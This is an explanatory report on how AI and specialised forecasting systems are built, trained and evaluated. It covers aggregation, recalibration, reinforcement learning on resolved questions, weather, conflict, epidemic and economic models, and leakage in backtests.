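After gathering evidence, the model needs a starting probability, which a base rate can supply. A base rate alone can perform surprisingly well. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, written with the forecasting start-up Mantic, uses a Metaculus scale on which answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of comparable questions had resolved "yes". A forecaster who gave 18.8% to every new question would have scored 22.3, about half the score of the best AI models.

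The usual failure is choosing a poor comparison class. Alur and colleagues list fixing on a wrong base rate among the main reasons that runs of their system differ. Some builders instead start from a prediction market price, if one exists, and adjust it in response to news. This goes wrong when the market's resolution criteria differ slightly from the question's.

When Murphy gave the model historical base rates for questions about data series, accuracy barely changed, because the model's own searches found better data. Supplying market prices improved the forecasts substantially, but few of the questions officials ask have a market.

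### Combining several forecasts

The same model can give different answers to the same question, because a different first search leads to different evidence. Most scaffolds therefore run the forecast several times and average the results. Suppose one run gives 50% and another 90%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, while the combined forecast of 70% has an error of 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the average error is 0.53 and the combined forecast's error is 0.49. Averaging the forecasts lowers the error by 0.04 either way, and this reduction always equals the variance of the individual forecasts.

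In Alur and colleagues' test, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. Taking the median worked equally well. On a harder set of market questions, most of the improvement came from the first five runs.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that every run makes, such as relying on the same wrong article. Using different models helps if their errors differ. Mantic found that combining GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro helped little because their forecasts were so similar, whereas adding Grok 4 helped more because its forecasts differed from theirs more often. Adding weak forecasters eventually makes the combined forecast worse. When Metaculus combined the top bots of its spring 2026 tournament, groups of two to ten all did somewhat better than the best bot alone, but larger groups got worse.

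In Alur and colleagues' test, a simple average of the ten forecasts did better than having another model read them all and reason its way to a final probability. That model gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168. Making it pick one of the ten forecasts was worse still, at 0.1191. Alur and colleagues then used a supervisor that looks for the facts on which the runs disagree, such as a base rate, and searches for those. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average only if it has high confidence in the change. This scored 0.1125, but when Murphy tried a version of the method, it did worse than a plain average.

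### Recalibration and caps

The combined forecast may still be systematically too cautious or too bold. Platt scaling corrects this by stretching or shrinking the forecast on the log-odds scale. If *p* is the original probability and *p′* the corrected one,

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

Builders can estimate *a* and *b* from past forecasts. An *a* above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, and *b* shifts them all towards "yes" or "no". Alur and colleagues set *b* to zero and, following earlier theoretical work, set *a* to √3, about 1.73. For a forecast of 70%, the odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and their natural logarithm is 0.847. Multiplying by √3 gives 1.468, which corresponds to a probability of 81%.

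This correction helps only if the original forecasts were too cautious. Moving from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, and otherwise makes it worse. Alur and colleagues found that their model hedged towards 50%, and recalibration improved its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They report the same score for the complete system, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds after recalibration. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones.

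Newer models may need less calibration correction. Cassi skips this step because it finds current models broadly well calibrated, and Murphy found no clear gain from it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correction fitted to an older model can make a newer one overconfident, so builders should recheck it after every upgrade.

Officials should also ask whether a forecast has been through this step, because it can change what they decide. With *a* at 1.73, a 15% flood risk becomes 4.7%, so an agency that acts at 10% would wait. The temperature scaling that backfired in Feng and colleagues' experiments uses the same formula with *b* set to zero.

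Many scaffolds cap extreme forecasts as a last step. Murphy's scaffold, for example, keeps submitted forecasts between 2% and 98%. Scaffolds do this because one confident mistake, perhaps from a misread date, can outweigh many good forecasts, especially under the logarithmic scores that Metaculus uses. Under those scores, raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2% lowers the score by about 2 points if the event doesn't happen and raises it by about 300 if it does. The change therefore improves the average score if events that the model puts at 0.1% happen more than about once in 160 times.

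The same cap can be a serious defect for a policymaker worried about disasters. A system with a 2% floor reports a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-hundred risk both as 2%, which overstates the first by a factor of twenty.

### Three designs compared

Cassi, Bridgewater and Mantic have arranged these stages differently.

| System | Research | Forecast | Final steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | Writes sub-questions, searches, then filters the results | Several models forecast (o3 and GPT-5 in late 2025) | Another model weighs their reasoning and checks the result against any market price |
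| AIA Forecaster | Ten agents search separately | Each agent gives a probability | A supervisor investigates disagreements, then Platt scaling |
| Mantic | Research agents produce one summary | A prediction model estimates when the event will happen | The program reads off the probability at the deadline |

Bridgewater's ten agents research separately, so one agent's bad source doesn't necessarily affect the others, but searching costs roughly ten times as much as it would with one agent. In Mantic's design, a mistake in the research summary affects every forecast made from it.

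Mantic's model describes several scenarios, gives each a weight and specifies how soon the event would happen in each. The forecast is the weighted average across these scenarios, not a probability the model states directly. Suppose the model gives a 30% weight to a crisis with an 80% chance of an attack before the deadline, and a 70% weight to a continued stand-off with a 5% chance. The forecast is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5% = 27.5%. Because the probabilities for all dates come from one curve, the probability of an attack by June can never exceed the probability of an attack by December. Separate forecasts for each date can easily contradict each other in this way.

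Cassi's distinctive step is comparing its forecast with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. Bastani and colleagues report that this improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in July 2026 that Cassi's overall architecture had stayed the same, with refinements to how it gathers and organises information.

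Giving a system the market price can make it hard to tell how much the system itself contributes. By August 2026, according to Dominus, no forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten the prices supplied with the market questions by more than luck could explain, given how many forecasters there were. Results without prices are more useful to officials whose questions have no market. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it, and the price alone scored 0.096.

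### What measurably improves accuracy

Some of the clearest evidence is about which model to use and how long it should reason. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt on different models and settings. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points a question at high reasoning effort and 4.6 at standard effort, on a scale where zero is the average of these bots. The higher setting scored better in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared. If effort made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen about once in 256 times, but the pairs aren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

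Scaffolds have become more valuable. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the top five scaffolded bots beat a simple bot on the same model by 5 to 11 points a question. Models alone were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead corresponds to about six to twelve months of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Metaculus's conclusion that a good scaffold is worth nine months of progress in the underlying model. Luck probably inflates this estimate, because the five bots were picked after the event for their scores. But people in the field told the blog's author, Scott Alexander, that by mid-2026 the estimate was too low.

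*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a controlled experiment by FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecaster, in which only the scaffold changed. FutureSearch ran the same models with the same prompts in its own scaffold and in the kits that the models' makers supply. It tested them on 1,907 resolved questions, using a frozen copy of the web from before each was settled. The maker's kit improved GPT-5.5's score by 0.009, at about four times the cost, but made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at the same effort. A builder who had tested only GPT-5.5 might have switched the other model to the more expensive option for no benefit.

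Surveys of bot makers provide weaker evidence, since they only show which features correlate with high scores. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) covers 39 responses collected after the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of them from prize winners. Bots with more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). Among the winners, bots that capped their forecasts (0.48) or calculated base rates explicitly (0.38) also tended to score higher.

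When Metaculus repeated the survey in spring 2026, those correlations were 0.19, −0.03 and 0.02. It tested 33 features and, after correcting for that number, found no statistically significant link between any of them and performance. Bots that combined several forecasts did slightly worse than the rest, although the experiments show that averaging helps. Their makers may have differed in other ways, such as using cheaper models.

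The interviews suggest that builders often add stages without checking whether they work. One bot made 54 forecasts per question by giving six models low, middle and high scenarios and splitting each scenario in three again, but it was among the less competitive bots in the group. The builder of one of the best bots told Dhawka and colleagues that "complexity is unintuitively bad". Only two of the 15 builders described testing changes on past questions. Testing on 100 questions can cost $100, and hobbyists have little money for this, but a government could easily afford the roughly $2,000 that FutureSearch pays to run its full set.

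### Training on resolved questions

Builders can also train the model itself on questions whose answers are known. They choose events that happened after the model's training data ends, so that it can't recall the outcomes. The model researches or reads about each event using only information from before an earlier date, then gives a probability, and the training program rewards it based on the outcome.

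The most common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several forecasts of the same event. Suppose four attempts give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative Brier score, their rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.30. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning behind the last two forecasts, which scored above average, and less likely to repeat the reasoning behind the first two. A single outcome is a noisy signal, because a forecast of 80% may have been too high even though the event happened. Over thousands of questions, however, a model gets the highest average reward by reporting the true frequencies.

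Standard GRPO can spoil this because it also divides each group's rewards by their spread. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division changes the probability that training aims for. For forecasts close to 10% on events that do happen 10% of the time, the rewards vary about nine times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore gives the rare "yes" cases less relative weight. By the paper's formula, training then pushes the forecasts as if the true chance were only about 1.2%. The paper's experiments confirmed that the division made probabilities worse but barely affected how often the model's favoured outcome was right, so a builder who checked only that would miss the problem.

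In early work, Turtel and colleagues (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*) had two models with 14 billion parameters produce pairs of forecasts, and trained them to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome. This improved accuracy, but ranking pairs this way encourages exaggerated forecasts, as does scoring by plain distance. *Future-as-Label* (2026) instead uses a logarithmic score, which rewards honest probabilities. Its trained model has 32 billion parameters and scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions (lower is better), against 0.211 for a model seven times as large without this training.

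Resolved questions are scarce, so other researchers generate them from the news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 generated questions and 2,000 from Metaculus. Many of the questions are open-ended, so the model must name an outcome and give its probability. Using the Brier score as the only reward did little to encourage attempts at hard questions, and adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share of "Unknown" replies to about 4%. The trained model forecast about as well as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which is 15 times as large. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the work, reports that training on the generated questions without filtering them made forecasts worse.

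Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on the Metaculus scale described above rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research summaries and scenario tools, the gain was about 3 points instead of 7. The trained model also made different mistakes from the commercial ones. The best mix of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

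In these projects the model learned to interpret evidence it had not collected itself. Several 2026 successors also train the model to search. Ye and colleagues trained a model to research each event at several dates before the outcome, which improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are on the doubled scale and include questions with many possible answers; spreading the probability evenly across the answers scored 0.771. The researchers then swapped evidence between the trained and untrained models and showed that the trained one was better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

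In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, which then made 2.25 search attempts per forecast instead of 3.8. It scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. The saving is more impressive than the 0.002 lead, which is probably within the margin of error. FutureSearch's comparisons have a margin of about 0.003 with 1,810 questions, which suggests one of about 0.008 for the 265 questions here.

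*FutureWorld* (2026) trains on questions that are still open and uses the answers once they are known, so the outcomes can't have been in the training data. Its forecasts generally improved over eight days of training. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* provides code and data for the simpler approach, so anyone can now try it. With the open model GLM-5.3, training reduced the Brier score on later events from 0.205 to 0.153. Always giving the base rate from the training questions scored 0.229.

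### One question from start to finish

Alexander tried FutureSearch's forecaster on a project by Silicon Valley philanthropists to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. To make the question precise, Alexander asked how likely it was that the US rate of these infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the forecaster had launched three subagents, read 16 websites and begun looking into whether a technical standard for cleaning indoor air could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

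The explanation listed several obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines has failed. The project's own plan puts products at least five to seven years away, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use. Many people won't regularly use a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. The United States doesn't routinely count colds, so a 50% fall would be hard to demonstrate.

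Unlike the others, that last reason lowers the chance of a "yes" resolution but not the chance that people will catch fewer colds. A health ministry deciding whether to support the project cares about the colds, so it should ask separately how likely they are to halve and how likely it is that anyone could measure the drop.

Alexander then put the question to a rival system from the company Preseen, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster, who said 5–10% depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. The agreement suggests that 7% wasn't just a chance result of one run or one scaffold, and that an official can get roughly the answer a skilled person would have given for $8.

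It doesn't show that the answer is right. All three forecasters could draw on the same published evidence, and the two AI systems may run on similar models. According to FutureSearch's explanation, success would be extremely hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If AI speeds up medical research more than all three expected, their forecasts are too low. Even the outcome in 2040 will reveal little, because colds failing to halve would be unsurprising whether the true chance was 7% or 25%. A quicker check would be to collect and score forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether one of the project's treatments will enter a late-stage trial by 2030.

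## Specialised forecasting models that governments already use

Governments relied on automated forecasts long before language models could make them. A hurricane model can't forecast elections, but it makes the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year, so its record is much easier to judge than that of a general AI forecaster.

A specialised model has to beat a naive forecast that anyone could make, such as "the same as last month". The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) reports this comparison as skill:

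Skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A model with a skill of 0 is no better than the naive forecast, and a perfect model has a skill of 100.

Most of these models forecast quantities, such as millimetres of rain or numbers of deaths, so their makers often use an extension of the Brier score called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be *x* or less, and *y* is the actual figure, then

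CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when *x* is at least *y*, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier score for every possible threshold. Suppose 20 mm of rain falls. A forecaster who said "10 mm" scores 10, the size of the error. One who gave equal chances to 10 mm and 20 mm scores 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

### Weather: AI models at the European Centre

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services across Europe. Its traditional model solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. In February 2025, it began running an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the physics model. ECMWF (2025) estimated that an AIFS forecast needs about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one.

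AIFS learned from decades of reconstructed past weather. It predicts the atmosphere a short time ahead from its current state, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next. Early AI weather models produced overly smooth forecasts because their training penalised squared error. If a storm could be in either of two places, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is a weak storm spread across both. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that the newer version avoids this by training on a score based on the CRPS. It adds random noise to produce 51 forecasts, which together give a range of possible weather. ECMWF put this version into operation in July 2025.

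*Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the AI model's errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% lower than the physics model's. For rain, the improvement amounted to between half a day and a day of extra warning. The AI model was also much better at locating tropical cyclones, but usually worse at predicting their strength, which it tended to underestimate.

When up to 446 mm of rain fell in a day on the southern Alps in April 2025, both systems gave early signs of an extreme event, but the AI system underpredicted the rain by more. Its coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart instead of 9 km, may be one reason. A civil protection agency that cares mainly about extremes therefore can't rely on the AI system's average improvement.

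The AI model still needs the physics system, because it starts each forecast from that system's estimate of current conditions. ECMWF says tests before a major upgrade of the physics system showed that the AI model's temperature errors would rise by up to 20%. ECMWF retrained the AI model on data from the upgraded system, and the new versions of both went live in May 2026. An agency that buys an AI forecaster could face the same problem whenever someone else changes the data the forecaster depends on.

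### Weather: hurricanes

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position and wind speed of every tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, up to five days ahead. Its specialists compare many models and write the official forecast themselves. After the season, the centre measures the distance between each forecast position and the storm's actual position. It compares these errors with those of a simple baseline model that uses only the storm's recent motion and the history of past storms.

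AI models entered this process in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with a model from Google DeepMind and with older models. The table gives average position errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). Within each ocean, all forecasters were scored on the same set of forecasts.

| Forecaster, 2025 | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
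|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 49.2 | 168.5 | 41.1 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 41.4 | 173.1 | 38.7 | 87.3 |
| ECMWF physics model | 65.2 | 174.5 | 54.0 | 136.1 |
| US physics model (GFS) | 78.9 | 362.3 | 54.5 | 159.1 |
| Naive baseline | 191.0 | 428.8 | 149.0 | 403.7 |

Based on these errors, DeepMind's skill two days ahead in the Atlantic was 78, and the official forecast's was 74. DeepMind's lead on position is large for a first season, but the five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific. Many of these are successive forecasts of the same storm, so they are far from independent. On wind speed, DeepMind was about level with the official forecast in the Atlantic and worse at every range in the Pacific.

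In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. That was broadly true of the older models, but the 2025 position errors don't support it for DeepMind's model. His warning against judging a model by one storm is sounder.

The best-known storm of that season was Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5, the strongest class. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that about three days before landfall, the DeepMind model made NHC's forecasters unusually confident that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. When Melissa became a hurricane, they forecast that it would reach Category 5, which they had never done for a storm at that stage.

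NHC has not yet published its verification for 2026. Local 10's *AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports unofficial figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, which run to 6 September and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's position errors were up to 30% smaller than NHC's at five days, while its wind-speed errors were about the same. These figures are weak evidence about the Atlantic, which had only one hurricane all year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). That hurricane, Isaias, struck the western Florida Panhandle in October. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) says that DeepMind's model pointed there from the start, while conventional models initially pointed to Louisiana.

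A more accurate model can still be awkward to use. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted track jumped back and forth between runs. NHC's forecast shifted steadily east, and Franklin judged that it settled on the right track sooner. NHC gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because a county can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again.

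In 2026 the US National Hurricane Center added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists consult, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The specialists still decide which models suit a given storm, and they use live aircraft and satellite observations of the storm's structure.

### Conflict: why "no change" is hard to beat

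VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run it. Its models use data on recent deaths, political institutions, economic conditions and violence in neighbouring areas. Each month they produce forecasts for up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 km across. VIEWS publishes the results openly, and its partners have included Britain's foreign ministry and UN agencies.

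The naive forecast, that next month will resemble the last one, is hard to beat because violence persists. Most countries have no conflict deaths in a given month and will have none in the next, while a country in a civil war will probably still be in it a month later.

VIEWS held a competition to forecast changes in deaths across Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. *United They Stand* (Vesco et al., 2022) found that a simple combination of the entries did better than the average entry. But on one of the competition's scores, a forecast of no change anywhere beat every model submitted.

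The score, which was meant to reward forecasters for getting the direction of change right, was partly to blame. Bracher and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* that it often gave forecasters a reason to report a smaller change than they expected. In the next VIEWS challenge, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, forecasters had to give a full range of possible death tolls with probabilities, and the main score was the CRPS. One of the benchmarks treated each of a country's last 12 monthly death tolls as equally likely to recur.

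Outbreaks of conflict in peaceful countries are the hardest to forecast and often matter most to a government hoping to prevent a war. Mueller and Rauh (2022) call this *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*. In a country already at war, recent deaths provide most of the useful information. A peaceful country has no recent conflict deaths, and poverty or weak institutions change too slowly to show when fighting might start. Mueller and Rauh instead look for early signs in the topics of millions of newspaper articles.

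Even a useful warning system may barely improve the average score. Suppose that 100 countries are at peace and two of them will see an outbreak in the next year. Giving every country a 2% risk has an expected Brier score of 0.0196. If a model can pick out ten countries that each have a 15% risk, three-quarters of all outbreaks would be expected in that group. A ministry with enough analysts to watch ten countries would find this very helpful. Yet the expected score improves only to 0.0177, because the other 90 countries were already easy to forecast.

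### Epidemics: good on deaths, poor at turning points

In April 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams from universities and companies submitted weekly forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each state, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. Each forecast gave a range of figures with probabilities. The Hub combined them into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC published.

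In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer and colleagues (2022) scored the forecasts of deaths up to October 2021. They compared each model with a baseline that predicted the latest weekly count would continue, with a margin of error based on past changes. Of the 27 models that took part consistently, only about two-thirds beat it. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecaster, and officials could not have known in advance which single model to trust instead.

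Forecasts of cases were much less reliable. Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined about 9.7 million of them in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Most models still beat the naive baseline overall, but they did worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the forecasts' 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases less than half the time.

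Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow infections by several weeks, so reported cases already give some warning. Case forecasts have no early signal as good as this. Case numbers depend on new variants, how people behave and how many get tested, and small errors in the growth rate compound. If 10,000 weekly cases double every week, there will be 160,000 after four weeks, but a model with growth of 50% a week predicts about 51,000. Combining models doesn't help much if most of them extend the same recent trend.

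The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts because too many reported counts had fallen outside the predicted ranges for long periods. It kept publishing forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions. This was a sensible response to a mixed record, and it was possible only because the Hub had stored every forecast and scored each type separately. Still, the failures came when waves were about to start, which is when hospitals most need a forecast.

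### Economy: the Bank of England's errors

Central banks set interest rates partly using forecasts, because a change in rates takes many months to affect prices. At the Bank of England, staff combine economic models with their own judgment, and the committee that sets rates agrees on the published forecast. In November 2021, the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 5% in April 2022. Inflation reached 9.0% that April and 11.1% in October 2022.

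The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had done about as badly. Much of the error came from shocks such as the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. But the review also found that the Bank's software was out of date and its main economic model had serious shortcomings, so staff relied on makeshift adjustments.

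Bernanke recommended that the Bank put less weight on its central forecast and publish alternative scenarios, such as what it would do if energy prices rose further. He also recommended that it routinely analyse its past errors and drop its "fan charts", which show uncertainty as widening bands around a forecast, because they conveyed little that the Bank couldn't explain more simply.

### Economy: a language model against professional forecasters

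The European Central Bank (ECB) has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999. Its panel predicts inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area, and the ECB uses the answers as evidence of what experts expect. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025), a research paper from Italy's central bank, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could match that panel. The system was not in official use.

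They gave the model the ECB's latest press release, recent economic data and earlier survey results, then asked it to answer 50 past surveys 2,368 times each, each time as a different invented economist. The training data could already have included the outcomes of 44 of the surveys, so the other six, from 2024 and early 2025, are the fairer test. The table gives each panel's average error on those six, in percentage points, based on its median answer.

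| Forecast | GPT-4o, current year | Human panel, current year | GPT-4o, next year | Human panel, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Economic growth | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o did better on four of these comparisons, the human panel did better on two, and they tied on two. That is too little evidence to rank them. The four surveys from 2024 all concerned the same 2024 inflation figure, so the test covers very few separate outcomes. Iadisernia and Camassa mark every difference in how often each side won as significant at the 1% level, but with six surveys, a given side would win all six by luck about 1.6% of the time. They appear to have counted thousands of nearly identical answers as separate evidence.

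The model's inputs also included earlier survey results, so it could have done well by staying close to what the human experts had said three months before. The study therefore doesn't show that a central bank could replace its panel with a language model, because the panel supplies one of the model's inputs.

The invented economists made no difference to accuracy, and their answers barely differed from one another. For next year's inflation, the spread (standard deviation) of the AI answers was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human panel. A central bank that read this agreement as certainty would be badly misled. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, so its errors are little evidence of what current models could do, but anyone repeating the test with a newer model should check whether this false agreement persists.

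### Why conflict forecasts can't earn trust the way weather forecasts did

The National Hurricane Center issued 538 forecasts for tropical cyclones in 2025, most covering several dates, and could check each one against what happened within five days. Its public database (National Hurricane Center, 2026) lists the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in forecasts made one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades.

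NHC also uses that history to show the public how wrong a forecast might be. The cone on a hurricane map shows where the storm's centre may go. It is made from circles along the predicted track, each sized to contain two-thirds of NHC's forecast errors from the previous five years. For 2026, the Atlantic circle at five days has a radius of 200 nautical miles. The cone lets a mayor see how far off forecasts have tended to be without having to understand the models.

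The same record let forecasters see quickly that a new kind of model worked well. They find it hard to explain why DeepMind's model gets a storm right, but within a season they could compare it with familiar models on hundreds of forecasts, without first having to trust its maker or understand how it works.

Conflict forecasters also publish thousands of numbers, but most are for places that stay peaceful and few are for the start of a war. If a system gave each of the 100 peaceful countries in the earlier example a 4% risk when the true risk was 2%, it would predict an average of four outbreaks a year instead of two. One year of outcomes would not reliably reveal the error, because even if 4% were right, there would be two or fewer outbreaks nearly a quarter of the time. Ten years of outcomes almost certainly would, but by then the researchers would probably have replaced the model several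 times, and the causes of war might have changed too.

Outcomes are also harder to establish for wars than for hurricanes. Satellites and aircraft can locate a hurricane to within a few miles, whereas counts of the dead in a war zone depend on who is able to report them. A three-year forecast takes three years to check. VIEWS can build a record much faster by forecasting whether existing wars will get worse next month, which is useful to aid agencies already working there. But that record would give a foreign minister very little help in judging a warning that a peaceful country is about to collapse.

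## Testing forecasters on past events

A forecast about a treaty or a coup may take months to resolve, which is too slow for builders who want to know whether a change to their system has helped. They therefore rely heavily on backtests, tests on events that have already happened. The forecaster answers a question as of a past date, using only information from before that date, and gets a score immediately.

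A builder can rerun a model on thousands of past questions with one thing changed. People can't be retested this way, because they remember their first answer and often the outcome. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same research summaries and the same prompt on 1,417 questions. The Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129 with the newer model, a difference that must be due to either the change of model or luck.

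A backtest depends on keeping the outcome from the forecaster. Leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster during the test, which can happen in several ways.

### Why a little leakage matters

Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give a 30% chance to an event that later happened. Its squared error would be 0.49. If traces of the outcome in its training data move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.1225. In general, leakage that closes a fraction *w* of the gap between forecast and outcome multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)².

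Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested this formula by training two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's news articles stated how the test questions had turned out. One such article per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. A leaky backtest therefore overstates a forecaster's skill most on surprising events, which are often the ones a government most wants to be warned about.

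### Outcomes in the training data

Builders usually test a model on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data is supposed to end. Companies publish this date to tell users when answers may be out of date, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has no later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. It answered that it had no record of President Biden meeting Xi Jinping in 2023. When a prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit.

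The safest approach is to use only questions that resolved after the model's release. But companies now release models sooner after the training cutoff and replace them faster, so this leaves fewer questions, and most of them concern events only a short time ahead.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about past events only partly removes the advantage that knowledge gives it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 Metaculus questions, telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without the instruction, the models did far better on events they could have seen in training than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48% of that gap overall, and 33% on politics and geopolitics. Human forecasters scored 0.243 on the later questions and 0.232 on the earlier ones, so the later questions weren't much harder.

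A model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Li and colleagues found that 98.8% of the explanations from models trained to reason at length mentioned nothing from after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. But some violations were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing ratification votes in Turkey and Hungary that took place after the cutoff.

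Some of the drop in accuracy after a model's cutoff may occur because the model has more information about the period just before the cutoff, and that information becomes less useful as time passes. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff therefore can't prove or rule out leakage.

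An evaluator needs an outside comparison to separate the two effects. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell abruptly by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage, although only 60 of the questions came from before that date. They found no significant leakage in five models with suspicious scores, but those tests could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.05.

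### Pages that changed after their date

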